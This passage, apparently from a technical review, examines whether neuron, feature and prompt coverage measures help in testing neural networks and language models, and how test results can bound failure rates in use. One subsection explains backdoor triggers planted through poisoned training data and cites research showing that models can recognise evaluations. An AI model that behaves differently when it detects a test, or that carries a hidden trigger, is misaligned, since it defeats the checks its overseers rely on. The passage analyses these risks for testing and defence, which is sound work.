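They then removed 100 such features per layer from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, on texts where the feature was active. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the predicted word more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group. So at least some features affect the output in the way their words suggest. This doesn't show that a feature represents an abstract concept like reasoning or deception. The other three-quarters may also be useful, for instance by directing the model's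 attention to earlier words, which a list of favoured words wouldn't reveal.

A tester could apply both kinds of check before counting a feature: insert its typical words into unrelated text, paraphrase the texts that activate it, and remove the feature to see whether the answer changes. This looks feasible, since Ma and colleagues needed about two hours on one graphics processor to look for counterexamples to up to 20 features. At that rate, the 214 missing toxicity features would take roughly a day. Features that fail could stay on the list under a more modest label, such as "the phrase 'Let's break down'".

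### Counting written requirements instead

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing programs that a language model has written from a description. The score is the share of requirements in the description that at least one test checks, and the method does not use hidden features.

One description specifies a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, or returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the generated program leaves out the −1 case. Two ordinary tests can run every line, so code coverage is 100%, but prompt coverage shows that neither test checked that case.

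To match tests with requirements, Tambon and colleagues ask a language model whether a test follows from the description. They then ask again while increasing the attention that the model pays to one requirement. The test T covers requirement Rᵢ if

H(T | extra attention to Rᵢ) − H(T | full description) < τ

where H measures how surprised the model is by the answer "yes", and τ is a threshold of zero or slightly below. The calculation does use the internal workings of a model, but only to judge the tests. It doesn't measure what they exercise inside the model that wrote the program.

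Tambon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano write extra tests for 156 faulty programs that the existing tests had missed. The model received either the description with the unchecked requirements marked or the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked. A program counts as faulty if it fails the benchmark's own tests, and a new test detects the fault if the faulty program fails it and a correct program passes.

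| | Code coverage | Prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, 88 programs: behaved differently from a correct one | 61.4% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval+: fault detected | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, 68 programs: behaved differently from a correct one | 51.5% | 76.5% |
| LiveCodeBench: fault detected | 23.5% | 57.4% |

Prompt coverage clearly did better, but better targets explain only part of the gap. Many tests guided by code coverage reached the fault but failed to detect it, probably because the model had copied the expected answer from the faulty code. The description gave the model a better source of expected answers as well as a better list of gaps. Supplying the description in both cases would separate the two effects. Tests guided by code coverage also found nine faults that prompt coverage missed, so the two methods are worth combining.

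The approach could extend to a chatbot with a written policy, although Tambon and colleagues tested it only on short Python problems. Its units are much easier to interpret than autoencoder features, and a developer can see immediately why each one matters. But the approach can't find gaps in the requirements. If nobody wrote down how the chatbot should handle a threat phrased as a joke, prompt coverage can reach 100% even if no test includes one.

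## Whether higher coverage goes with more faults found

Raising coverage is only worthwhile if test suites with higher coverage also find more faults. Researchers have been testing this for neuron coverage criteria since 2019, and most of their results are discouraging. The results are also hard to compare because researchers define faults in different ways.

### What counts as a fault

Most studies count adversarial examples as faults, and a program can easily make thousands of these from images that already have labels. Other studies count natural errors, where the network misclassifies a real, unaltered image or text. Natural errors are closer to what developers worry about, but an accurate network makes few of them, and people have to label the inputs to find them. A tester can also cluster errors that seem to share a cause and count each cluster as one fault.

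Whether we count errors or clusters of errors can change which suite looks better. Suppose one suite of 1,000 digit images contains 40 natural errors, of which 35 are 4s with a closed top and five are 7s with a crossbar. Another contains 300 adversarial examples, all produced by the same attack, which makes the network read a 1 as a 7. The second suite has more errors, but they form only one cluster, so a developer would probably learn more from the two clusters in the first.

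### How coverage rises without any errors

Adding almost any inputs to a test suite tends to raise its coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues showed this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), using the ResNet-20 network and a suite of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The suite's k-multisection coverage was 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.5%. Ma and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison, so the rise they saw with adversarial examples may have come simply from adding more images.

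More varied tests can also raise coverage without exposing any faults. Ren and colleagues measured boundary coverage in the language model Llama-2, using only texts that it classified correctly. Coverage was 31.3% with 2,500 texts from one class and 32.7% with 5,000 texts from that class, but 45.0% with 5,000 texts from two classes.

Researchers can control for size by comparing suites of the same size, or by adding inputs that cause errors to one copy of a suite and the same number of harmless inputs to another. Neither method fully removes the effect of variety, since one suite of 1,000 inputs can still be more varied than another.

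### Comparing suites of the same size

Chen and colleagues applied the first method to nine networks for images, driving and speech. For each network and each type of adversarial example, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. The correlation is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by that share, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

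The table shows some of the results. FGSM is a fast attack that takes a single gradient step, while C&W searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input. The last row shows the correlation between coverage and the share of errors on natural images only.

| Network and fault | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong neuron activation | Surprise (likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
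| LeNet-5, FGSM | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, FGSM | −0.34 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20, C&W | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Dave (steering), part of view blocked | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Dave (steering), lighting changed | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| Chauffeur (steering), part of view blocked | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| VGG-19, natural errors | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.07 |

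The correlation between k-multisection coverage and the number of faults found was at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and it was negative in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five neuron criteria, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five combinations.

The sign of the correlation also depends on the criterion and the kind of fault. For the steering network Chauffeur, suites with more blocked images had much lower k-multisection coverage and much higher strong neuron activation coverage. Blocked images may push some neurons above their training range but otherwise produce similar activations, and so cover fewer of the sections within that range. For Dave, the correlation for strong neuron activation coverage was 0.53 with blocked images and −0.65 with changed lighting. A tester who doesn't know what kind of fault a network has therefore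 can't tell whether a higher score is a good sign.

Surprise coverage, which measures how far activations lie from those in the training data, looks much better. Its likelihood version had correlations above 0.5 for five of the nine networks. But the correlation was close to zero for one of the two ImageNet networks and negative for the network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to these networks' lower accuracy, because the method compares each input with training examples of the class the network predicts.

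The good results also depend on where the tester sets the upper limit on surprise. Chen and colleagues had set it at the most surprising input available. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising 10%, the correlation for LeNet-5 under FGSM fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and for ResNet-20 from 0.71 to −0.86. This makes sense if many adversarial inputs lie above the new limit, because suites with more of them then have fewer inputs left to fill the buckets below it. The limit is supposed to remove irrelevant inputs, but nobody has a reliable rule for choosing it.

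To study natural errors, Chen and colleagues built test suites entirely from ordinary test inputs. Of 61 correlations between coverage and faults found, 45 were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. They suggest this is partly because accurate networks make too few natural errors for the suites to differ much.

That can't be the whole explanation, since VGG-19 gets about 35% of its ImageNet test images wrong. But random sampling still keeps the number of errors nearly constant. A random suite of 1,000 images contains about 353 errors, give or take 15, whereas the mixed suites contained anywhere from 0 to 1,000 adversarial inputs. A criterion might miss a difference of 15 errors and still detect one of 300. The natural-error results are therefore weaker evidence against coverage than they look. A better experiment would deliberately vary the share of natural errors.

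### Raising coverage on purpose

A coverage criterion could be poor at scoring test suites and still help a generator find faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by adding a coverage term to two standard attacks. The term rewards changes that spread activity more evenly across a layer, which activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks and counted an altered image as a fault if the network got it wrong.

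Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of faults, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The two strong positive correlations came from the same digit classifier under the same attack, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of zero, the correlation for that classifier and attack was −0.67. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, and sometimes with test suites for which the network mostly predicted a few classes.

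The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% when the term had its largest weight. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the attack has to compromise on its original goal to meet the new one. The experiment shows that pursuing neuron coverage can make errors harder to find, but it doesn't show that coverage carries no information about them. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they don't call it useless.

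In the same year, Shenao Yan and colleagues compared the fuzzer DeepHunter with PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient towards an error, and PGD found more faults. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) replicated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, using four data sets and nine networks and adding FGSM, a gradient attack that needs less computation. Gradient methods again found more faults.

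This comparison isn't entirely fair to the fuzzer, which can also rotate and blur images, while gradient methods only make small changes to pixel values. The two approaches may therefore find different kinds of fault. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. Training a network on examples from either DeepHunter or gradient attacks didn't repair the faults found by the other.

Yan and colleagues had attributed this to changes such as rotation. But when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to the kind of pixel changes that gradient attacks can make, training on gradient examples still didn't repair the faults it found. This is a reason to run both kinds of tool, even if the fuzzer finds fewer faults. The coverage feedback may not be responsible, though, because a fuzzer that made the same changes without it might find the same faults.

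### Retraining on the new tests

Finding more faults doesn't guarantee a better neural network. Programmers repair ordinary software by correcting the faulty code, but developers usually repair a network by adding the failed tests to its training data and retraining it, which can change how it behaves on many other inputs.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with robustness across 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 from scratch, then retrained each separately with three types of adversarial example to get the other 75. One of their measures of robustness, CLEVER, estimates how much an attacker must change an image to change the network's answer.

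Networks with higher neuron coverage on the standard test set were slightly less robust by this measure, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. After retraining, changes in coverage were mostly unrelated to changes in robustness, but for the CIFAR-10 networks, changes in top-k coverage correlated negatively with changes in robustness.

We can't tell from these results whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more faults in a given network. The first comparison used the same tests on different networks, so a higher score may just reflect a different architecture. Developers therefore shouldn't choose between two networks by comparing their coverage scores on the same test set.

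Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether coverage helps with retraining. They divided DeepHunter's examples into those that had raised coverage and those that hadn't, and retrained networks on each group. The resulting networks did not differ significantly in quality. If coverage identified the most informative tests, the networks retrained on the first group should have been better.

Chen et al. and Dong et al. explain their negative findings in the same way, citing earlier evidence that adversarial examples are scattered through the same regions of activation as ordinary inputs. If so, a criterion that only checks whether a test suite has reached a region is unlikely to distinguish the two.

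### Errors and harmless noise in language models

The most recent study, *Antidote or Placebo?*, tests coverage on language models and uses harmless inputs to control for size. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, split equally among the classes. They altered these texts to make a noise set of 5,000, in which the model's answers stayed the same, and an error set of 5,000, in which they changed. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

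The study covers three types of model. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT encode a text for tasks such as classification, GPT-2 and Llama-2 generate text word by word, and T5 does both. The table shows the average rise in each score for each type after noise or errors were added to the original texts. A rise of 0.01 is one percentage point, except for Neural Coverage, which has no fixed maximum.

| Criterion | Decoders (noise / errors) | Encoders (noise / errors) | Encoder-decoder (noise / errors) |
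|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.218 / 0.226 | 0.194 / 0.201 | 0.206 / 0.209 |
| Neural Coverage | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |
| Causality-aware | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

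In the decoders, adding errors raised coverage under the boundary criterion by 22.1 points, which would look impressive without the noise set, but adding harmless noise raised it by 21.6. In the encoder-decoder model, noise raised it more than errors did.

The paper gives the average advantage of errors over noise as 0.32 percentage points in its abstract and 0.28 in its results, but the 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type in its table average 0.23. The advantage is tiny whichever figure is right. The individual rows are more informative than the average, which mixes criteria with different scales.

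Even this small advantage may not come from the errors themselves. An attack keeps altering a text until the answer changes, so it may alter more words than the noise did. A stricter control would add noise to the same number of words, in the same positions, as the attack.

Some of the older criteria could hardly increase because BERT's coverage was already near 100% on the original texts. Neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, and k-multisection coverage with ten sections was 99.6%. At a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage started at 83.0%, and errors raised it to between 85.2% and 86.4%, depending on the attack.

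Adding either errors or noise to the test suite lowered Neural Coverage, which can fall when new inputs resemble existing ones. Neither this version nor the order-dependent one, which ignores inputs that would lower the score, significantly distinguished errors from noise for any type of model.

Causality-aware coverage, which counts detectable effects of one neuron on another, did better. In the decoders, errors raised it six times as much as noise did, and the difference was statistically significant for all three types of model. However, the scores were very low. Llama-2 scored 1.7% on the original texts and between 2.3% and 2.5% on the texts with added errors. A difference that is reliable between two sets of 5,000 texts could still be too small to help a tester judge a single suite.

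Ren and colleagues may have hidden some of the difference by averaging each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text before calculating coverage. If a misspelling strongly affects one token in a text of 30, the average can dilute the effect. Li and colleagues instead keep each feature's highest value over the tokens, which might separate errors from noise better or might just make the score more sensitive to both.

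The models are also old. BERT dates from 2018 and Llama-2 from 2023, and the largest model tested had seven billion parameters. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 110 million, 220 million and seven billion parameters, but these also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The results may carry over to current chatbots, but we can't assume so, especially because most of the tests involved picking a label rather than writing an open-ended answer.

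#### Using coverage to steer a text fuzzer

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps generate errors. They produced 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words.

| Method | Texts that changed the answer, out of 10,000 | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
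| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Using all three criteria raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%. This gain of 4.56 percentage points matches the paper's abstract, but its introduction gives 3.35. The combined method found 29% more errors, a larger improvement than the paper's phrase "slightly enhanced" suggests.

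But the methods produced the same number of texts, possibly in different amounts of time. At its success rate, the random method would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 errors. If measuring coverage makes each text take more than 29% longer to process, the random method would find more errors in the same time. The paper doesn't report the random method's time, so we can't tell which method finds errors faster.

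The guided fuzzer also puts altered texts back in the queue and alters them again, while the random baseline seems to start from the original texts each time. If so, part of the gain could come from making several changes to the same text instead of from coverage. Running a version that returns randomly chosen altered texts to the queue, without measuring coverage, would separate the two effects.

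On translation and summarisation, guidance by all three criteria also led to a larger drop in BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches a reference text. The drop was 10.65% instead of 7.11%. The larger drop is harder to interpret, because a summary should change if the alterations changed the meaning of the original text.

### The case that coverage measures variety

Coverage does much better as a measure of how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 original texts with two sets of near-copies, made by slightly altering a small sample of the originals. One set was as large as the original set and the other was larger. They expected the original texts to score highest, then the larger set of near-copies, then the smaller one. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation.

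The second half of this test is questionable because a criterion that only counted inputs would also score the larger set of near-copies above the smaller one. Comparing only the two sets of equal size avoids this problem, and the results are more favorable to coverage. The original texts scored higher in 30 of the 33 classification cases, and the other three were ties, all for neuron coverage at low thresholds, where the scores were close to 100%.

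The comparison of classes gave a similar result. In 30 of 33 cases, 5,000 texts from two classes scored higher than 5,000 from one class, and those scored higher than 2,500 from the same class.

This is useful if developers can label only a small part of a large collection. Choosing inputs that raise coverage should help them avoid near-copies and include more classes. Ren and colleagues suggest this use, but they didn't test whether it finds more faults than choosing inputs at random. If developers already know the classes, sampling equally from each would be simpler and wouldn't require access to the model's activations.

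A more varied test suite might also find more kinds of fault, even if the share of tests that produce errors doesn't rise. Suppose one suite has 200 errors with the same cause and another has 100 errors with 20 causes. A measure of variety should score the second suite higher, but in a study that counts errors, that score would look like a failure of coverage. Dong, Harel-Canada, Chen, Yang, Ren and their colleagues counted individual errors or measured robustness, so their results don't show whether coverage goes with the number of fault clusters.

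Some criteria have also had positive results. Yuan and colleagues found that Neural Coverage guided an image fuzzer to many more misclassified images than random changes did, although their random baseline skipped the validity check. Surprise coverage had some very high correlations when its limit was generous. These results suggest that coverage sometimes helps to find faults, but a criterion that works for one network and one kind of fault often fails for another.

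### What this means for hidden features

All five studies tested neuron criteria, and some added surprise or causality-aware coverage, but none measured feature coverage or feature-dependence coverage. In their generation experiments, Berthier and colleagues did not compare their method with neuron-guided or random generation at equal computing time. Li and colleagues measured improvement after training, not faults found.

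Hidden features might separate errors from noise better than single neurons do. If noise moves 1,000 neurons slightly in unrelated directions, a few may go outside the range seen in training and raise boundary coverage. In a feature that adds up all the neurons, those movements would mostly cancel out, but a change that moves many neurons together could shift the feature much more.

But an error doesn't have to shift the extracted features. An attack may work through a direction that PCA has dropped, especially where the features capture less than a fifth of the variance, as in the first two chosen layers of the clothing classifier. An adversarial image could then change the network's answer while every feature stays in its usual interval, and feature coverage would respond even less to errors than boundary coverage does.

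Comparing suites of equal size is even more important here. Because feature coverage requires a minimum share of tests in each interval, adding errors to a suite could lower its score just by making it larger.

### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would test the two uses of coverage separately, with natural faults and the same limits for every method.

To test whether coverage is a good way to score test suites, researchers would collect a large set of natural inputs that the network was not trained on, label them, and group the misclassified ones into clusters, all before looking at any coverage scores. They would then build many suites of 1,000 inputs, all with the same balance of classes. In some suites, the share of misclassified inputs would range from none to perhaps half. The others would each contain 100 misclassified inputs, drawn from between two and 40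 clusters.

For each suite, researchers would also build a control by replacing every error with a similar input that the network gets right. If feature coverage rises as much in the controls as in the suites with errors, it is measuring variety. If it rises more in the suites with errors, or predicts the number of clusters better than a simple measure of variety does, it adds information beyond variety. Researchers should choose the number of features, the intervals and the minimum share on a different network, because trying many settings and reporting the best one could easily produce a correlation by chance.

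A test of selection would use each method to choose 1,000 inputs from the same unlabelled collection for people to label. It would compare feature coverage with random choice, equal sampling from each class, and neuron coverage. For each method, it would count the natural faults and clusters found, which is what a developer with a limited labelling budget needs to know.

For generation, every tool would get the same seeds, the same permitted changes and the same total computing time, including the time it spends measuring coverage. The feature-guided tool would compete with at least these baselines:

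- random changes that can build up over several rounds, without coverage feedback
- a gradient attack such as PGD
- the same fuzzer guided by neuron or boundary coverage

People would judge a sample of the reported faults without knowing which tool produced them, and would discard unrealistic inputs and those whose correct answer had changed. The researchers would then compare the number of confirmed clusters. They would need to repeat this on several networks, including at least one recent language model, because results for one architecture have often not held for another.

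Feature coverage could be useful for some testing tasks and not others. It might help a developer choose which inputs to label but slow down a fuzzer, or it might guide a fuzzer well but give test suites misleading scores. In either case the developer could still use it for the task it helps with, but neither result would justify treating a high score as evidence that few faults remain.

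## Whether coverage supports a claim of safety

A developer whose test suite has full feature coverage and no failed tests may want to conclude that the network is safe to use. "Safe" has a narrow meaning here: the network rarely gives a wrong answer in service. (A fault in this section is whatever makes it give one.) The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The extracted features include everything that the network's behaviour depends on.
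2. Behaviour is uniform within an interval, so the network is either right on every input there or wrong on every input.
3. The oracle recognises every failure.
4. The tests reflect the use distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in service.

The developer needs the fourth premise to turn test results into a failure rate, because behaviour is at best roughly uniform. If the first three premises were exactly true, one passing test for every combination of intervals that occurs in use would rule out failures, and the fourth wouldn't matter.

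*Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020), a paper on perception in self-driving cars, calls the connection between high neuron coverage and safety "elusive". Covering features instead of neurons doesn't solve this problem, because every premise above can fail for features too.

### Features and intervals

Feature extraction can miss a rare feature or leave out most of a layer's variance. Even a feature the network uses may be the wrong one for the task. ISTQB's *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, a 2026 course outline from an international body that certifies software testers, warns that a network can learn spurious correlations and produce the right activations for the wrong reasons.

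Suppose a network detects wet roads by the reflections of street lamps. Wet, lit roads produce a high feature value and dry roads produce a low one, so a test suite with both covers the two intervals, and the network passes. On a wet road without street lamps, the feature value is low and the network wrongly answers "dry". The suite has already covered the interval containing that value, so the coverage report shows no gap.

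The second premise comes from equivalence partitioning, a method of testing ordinary software that divides inputs into groups the program should treat alike. If a ticket machine charges everyone under 16 the same fare, a correct fare for age 10 is a good reason to expect a correct fare for age 11, because the code only compares the age with 16. A neural network has no such rule. The tester sets the interval boundaries according to the spread of the training data, and the network's answers can change anywhere between them.

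Narrower intervals make uniform behaviour more plausible, but they increase the number of combinations to test. Even a very narrow interval doesn't guarantee uniform behaviour because, as ISTQB points out, many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular question 2% of the time, a single test of that question has a 98% chance of passing.

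### A fault inside a covered interval

Suppose a feature has ten intervals that occur equally often in use. The network is always right in nine of them and fails on 5% of the inputs in the tenth. A suite with one randomly chosen test in each interval has 100% coverage and a 95% chance of passing all ten tests. The failure rate in use is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or one input in 200.

In general, if interval i makes up a share pᵢ of use, fails on a share qᵢ of its inputs and contains nᵢ tests, then

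failure rate in use = Σ pᵢ · qᵢ

probability that every test passes = Π (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ

The product runs over all the intervals. Coverage appears in neither formula, and it stays at 100% however many tests the developer adds:

| Tests per interval | Total tests | Coverage | Probability that every test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 60% |
| 59 | 590 | 100% | 5% |

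The developer needs 590 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because nobody knows in advance which interval contains the fault. With tests drawn at random from use, the developer would need 598.

Spreading tests evenly over the intervals helps much more when a rare interval fails often. Suppose one of the ten intervals makes up only 0.1% of use, but the network fails on half of its inputs. Random sampling needs about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding a failure, while five tests in each interval, 50 in total, are enough. This is an advantage if the rare failures are dangerous and the tester can find or make realistic inputs for the interval.

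But those 50 tests don't directly give a failure rate. On average 5% of them fail, compared with 0.05% of inputs in use. To correct for this, the developer has to weight each interval's result by how often inputs fall in that interval in use, which means collecting data from the network in service.

### Random sampling from use

A more direct way to estimate the failure rate is to draw test inputs at random from real use and label them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

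p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the developer believed before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

By the same formula, passing all ten tests in the example supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 26%. Placing one test in each of ten equally common intervals doesn't lower that bound.

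Random sampling doesn't depend on hidden features or intervals, so it avoids the first two premises. It needs several other conditions:

- **The tests must be independent.** If a developer takes 3,000 frames from a single car journey, most of them resemble each other, and the bound is far too optimistic.
- **The tests must be new.** Developers who repair a network after a failure and run the same 3,000 tests again have fitted the network to the tests. They need a fresh sample.
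- **Use must not change.** Suppose night driving makes up 1% of use, and the network fails on 8% of night images but on no others. The failure rate is 0.08%, within the bound. If night driving grows to 30% of use, the rate rises to 2.4%, although the network is the same.

ISTQB recommends statistical testing partly because a model's training data never exactly match the conditions in which it operates. A sample from the original dataset can therefore give a misleading bound even before the model's use changes.

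The main limitation is the number of labeled tests required. A service that handles a million requests a day with a failure rate of 0.1% still fails 1,000 times a day. To support a rate of one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, which is far more than people can label. For rates this low, developers have to combine testing with safeguards that limit the damage when the network is wrong.

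#### Failures that the oracle misses

Both approaches need an oracle. If it recognises only half of all failures, the 3,000 passing tests bound the rate of recognised failures at 0.1% and the rate of all failures at 0.2%. In general, the developer has to divide the bound by the share of failures the oracle recognises, which is often unknown. A metamorphic test, for instance, misses every error the network makes on both the original and the altered input.

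ISTQB suggests consulting experts or using a second AI system to judge the outputs, but notes that experts can be wrong and that the second system may reproduce the errors of the first. Developers could estimate r by having people carefully label a random sample of the tests that the automatic oracle passed.

Coverage does not reveal a weak oracle, because the score depends only on activity inside the network. A test suite can reach 100% even if every answer is wrong and nobody checks any of them.

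### Planted triggers and test recognition

An attacker who can alter the training data may plant a trigger, an input pattern that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose, while the network behaves normally on all other inputs. Suppose the trigger requires three features to be in their top intervals at once, and each is there on 1% of ordinary inputs, independently of the others. All three then occur together on one ordinary input in a million.

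A random suite of 3,000 tests contains about 30 tests in each of these top intervals, which is enough to cover them with a minimum share of about 1%. The probability that at least one test in the suite contains all three together is about 0.3%. A suite can therefore have complete feature coverage without testing the trigger.

Counting combinations would help somewhat. Ten features with five intervals each have 15,000 three-way combinations, and a generator might try most of those that can occur. But the attacker can use four features, or a pattern that the extraction dropped because no image in the tester's data contained it. Ji and colleagues found that causality-aware coverage performed well on backdoored inputs, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such inputs to measure.

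Random sampling fails here for a different reason: the attacker shows the trigger on purpose, so the inputs no longer come from the distribution that was tested. The statistical claim is still correct for ordinary use, because a failure rate of one in a million is well below 0.1%. *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) lists detecting such backdoors as a separate task from measuring coverage.

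A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. This shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently when they do. A model that did behave differently could pass every test in a suite with full coverage and still fail in real use.

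### When the score becomes the goal

Developers can raise a coverage score without learning anything about safety, because the test generator may reach the uncovered intervals with inputs that could never occur. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that pursuing neuron coverage tended to produce less natural images and made attacks less successful.

Aiming for full coverage is likely to produce unrealistic inputs. *The Good and the Bad* (2022) shows that neuron coverage has an upper limit when testers draw their data only from inside a restricted domain. If realistic inputs can reach only 80 of 100 intervals, a generator with a target of 100% has to leave the realistic domain to reach the other 20. Those extra tests reveal little about how the network behaves in service, so a suite that stops at 80% is better despite its lower score.

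The developer can also raise the score without adding tests, by merging narrow intervals, dropping features that are hard to exercise, or lowering the minimum share. In the earlier example, the same 200 tests scored 29% with equal-width intervals and 71% with equal-count ones. If a contract or regulator required 70%, the developer would have a strong reason to choose equal-count intervals, even though they hid a gap.

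Developers can avoid some of these problems by setting the features, intervals and minimum share before they see any scores, and by having someone else approve later changes. They can list the intervals they believe no realistic input can reach, with reasons, instead of using noise to cover them. They can also keep generated tests separate from the random sample, because mixing 3,000 ordinary inputs with 3,000 generated ones would give a failure rate for a mixture that never occurs in use.

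### Code coverage in ordinary software

Code coverage has been studied for longer, and the evidence doesn't justify treating a high score as proof of quality there either. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many small, artificial faults each suite detected. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. They recommend using coverage to find under-tested code but not as a target. Real faults may differ from artificial ones, but the result resembles those for neural networks, where much of the apparent benefit of coverage also came from suite size.

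Safety engineers still require code coverage, because they use it as one part of a larger method. Ashmore and Banks describe how this works. Engineers write down what the software must do and derive the tests from those requirements, not from the code. Then they measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If every test passes but some code has not run, there are three possible explanations:

- The software is correct, but the requirements are incomplete.
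- The requirements are correct, but the software does something unnecessary.
- Both are correct, but the test suite is incomplete.

The engineers investigate each gap until they know which explanation applies. Most of the confidence comes from this comparison between the requirements and the code, and the coverage percentage adds little on its own. Ashmore and Banks also note that even full coverage with complete testing of the requirements doesn't guarantee error-free code.

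They argue that the method depends on four conditions, none of which holds for neural networks:

| Condition | Ordinary software | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Complete and verifiable | No complete list, because the task is open-ended |
| Breaking requirements into parts | Possible down to small units of code | Possible only to some extent |
| Structure and behaviour | Closely linked | Linked indirectly, in ways that nobody understands well |
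| Measuring coverage | Efficient | Optimised hardware may not give access to activations |

Many ordinary programs don't meet the ideal on the left-hand side, but engineers work hard to meet it in safety-critical software. Hidden features might strengthen the link between structure and behaviour if testers showed by intervention that the network uses them, but they wouldn't supply the missing requirements. When a tester finds an empty feature interval, there is usually no written statement of what the network should do there.

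### Standards and regulators

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published guidelines for testing AI in a 2020 technical report, TR 29119-11. The report lists six measures of neural-network coverage: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage (ISO/IEC, 2020). A separate clause deals with how effective they are. The list doesn't include coverage of hidden features.

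The Johner Institute, a consultancy, criticises the report for giving each measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining its validity. It also objects to counting a neuron as active when its output exceeds zero. This works for ReLU but not for the sigmoid function, whose outputs are always above zero, so a single test would cover every neuron in a sigmoid network.

Under a newer specification, TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), testers first identify risks, then judge their likelihood and consequences, and choose tests accordingly. The specification also includes a clause on specialist coverage measures. It states that conventional techniques such as branch testing address code-level elements rather than the model as a whole. To test the model, developers check whether it performs acceptably in its intended context and repeat the checks while it is in service.

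ISTQB warns more explicitly in its syllabus that structural coverage doesn't guarantee that a network will handle real-world variation. It describes neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage as helpful for finding untested areas, and recommends adding adversarial and metamorphic testing. It also notes that mature international functional safety standards don't yet include AI, and that some prohibit it. ISTQB is not a regulator, so its advice isn't binding.

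#### Aviation

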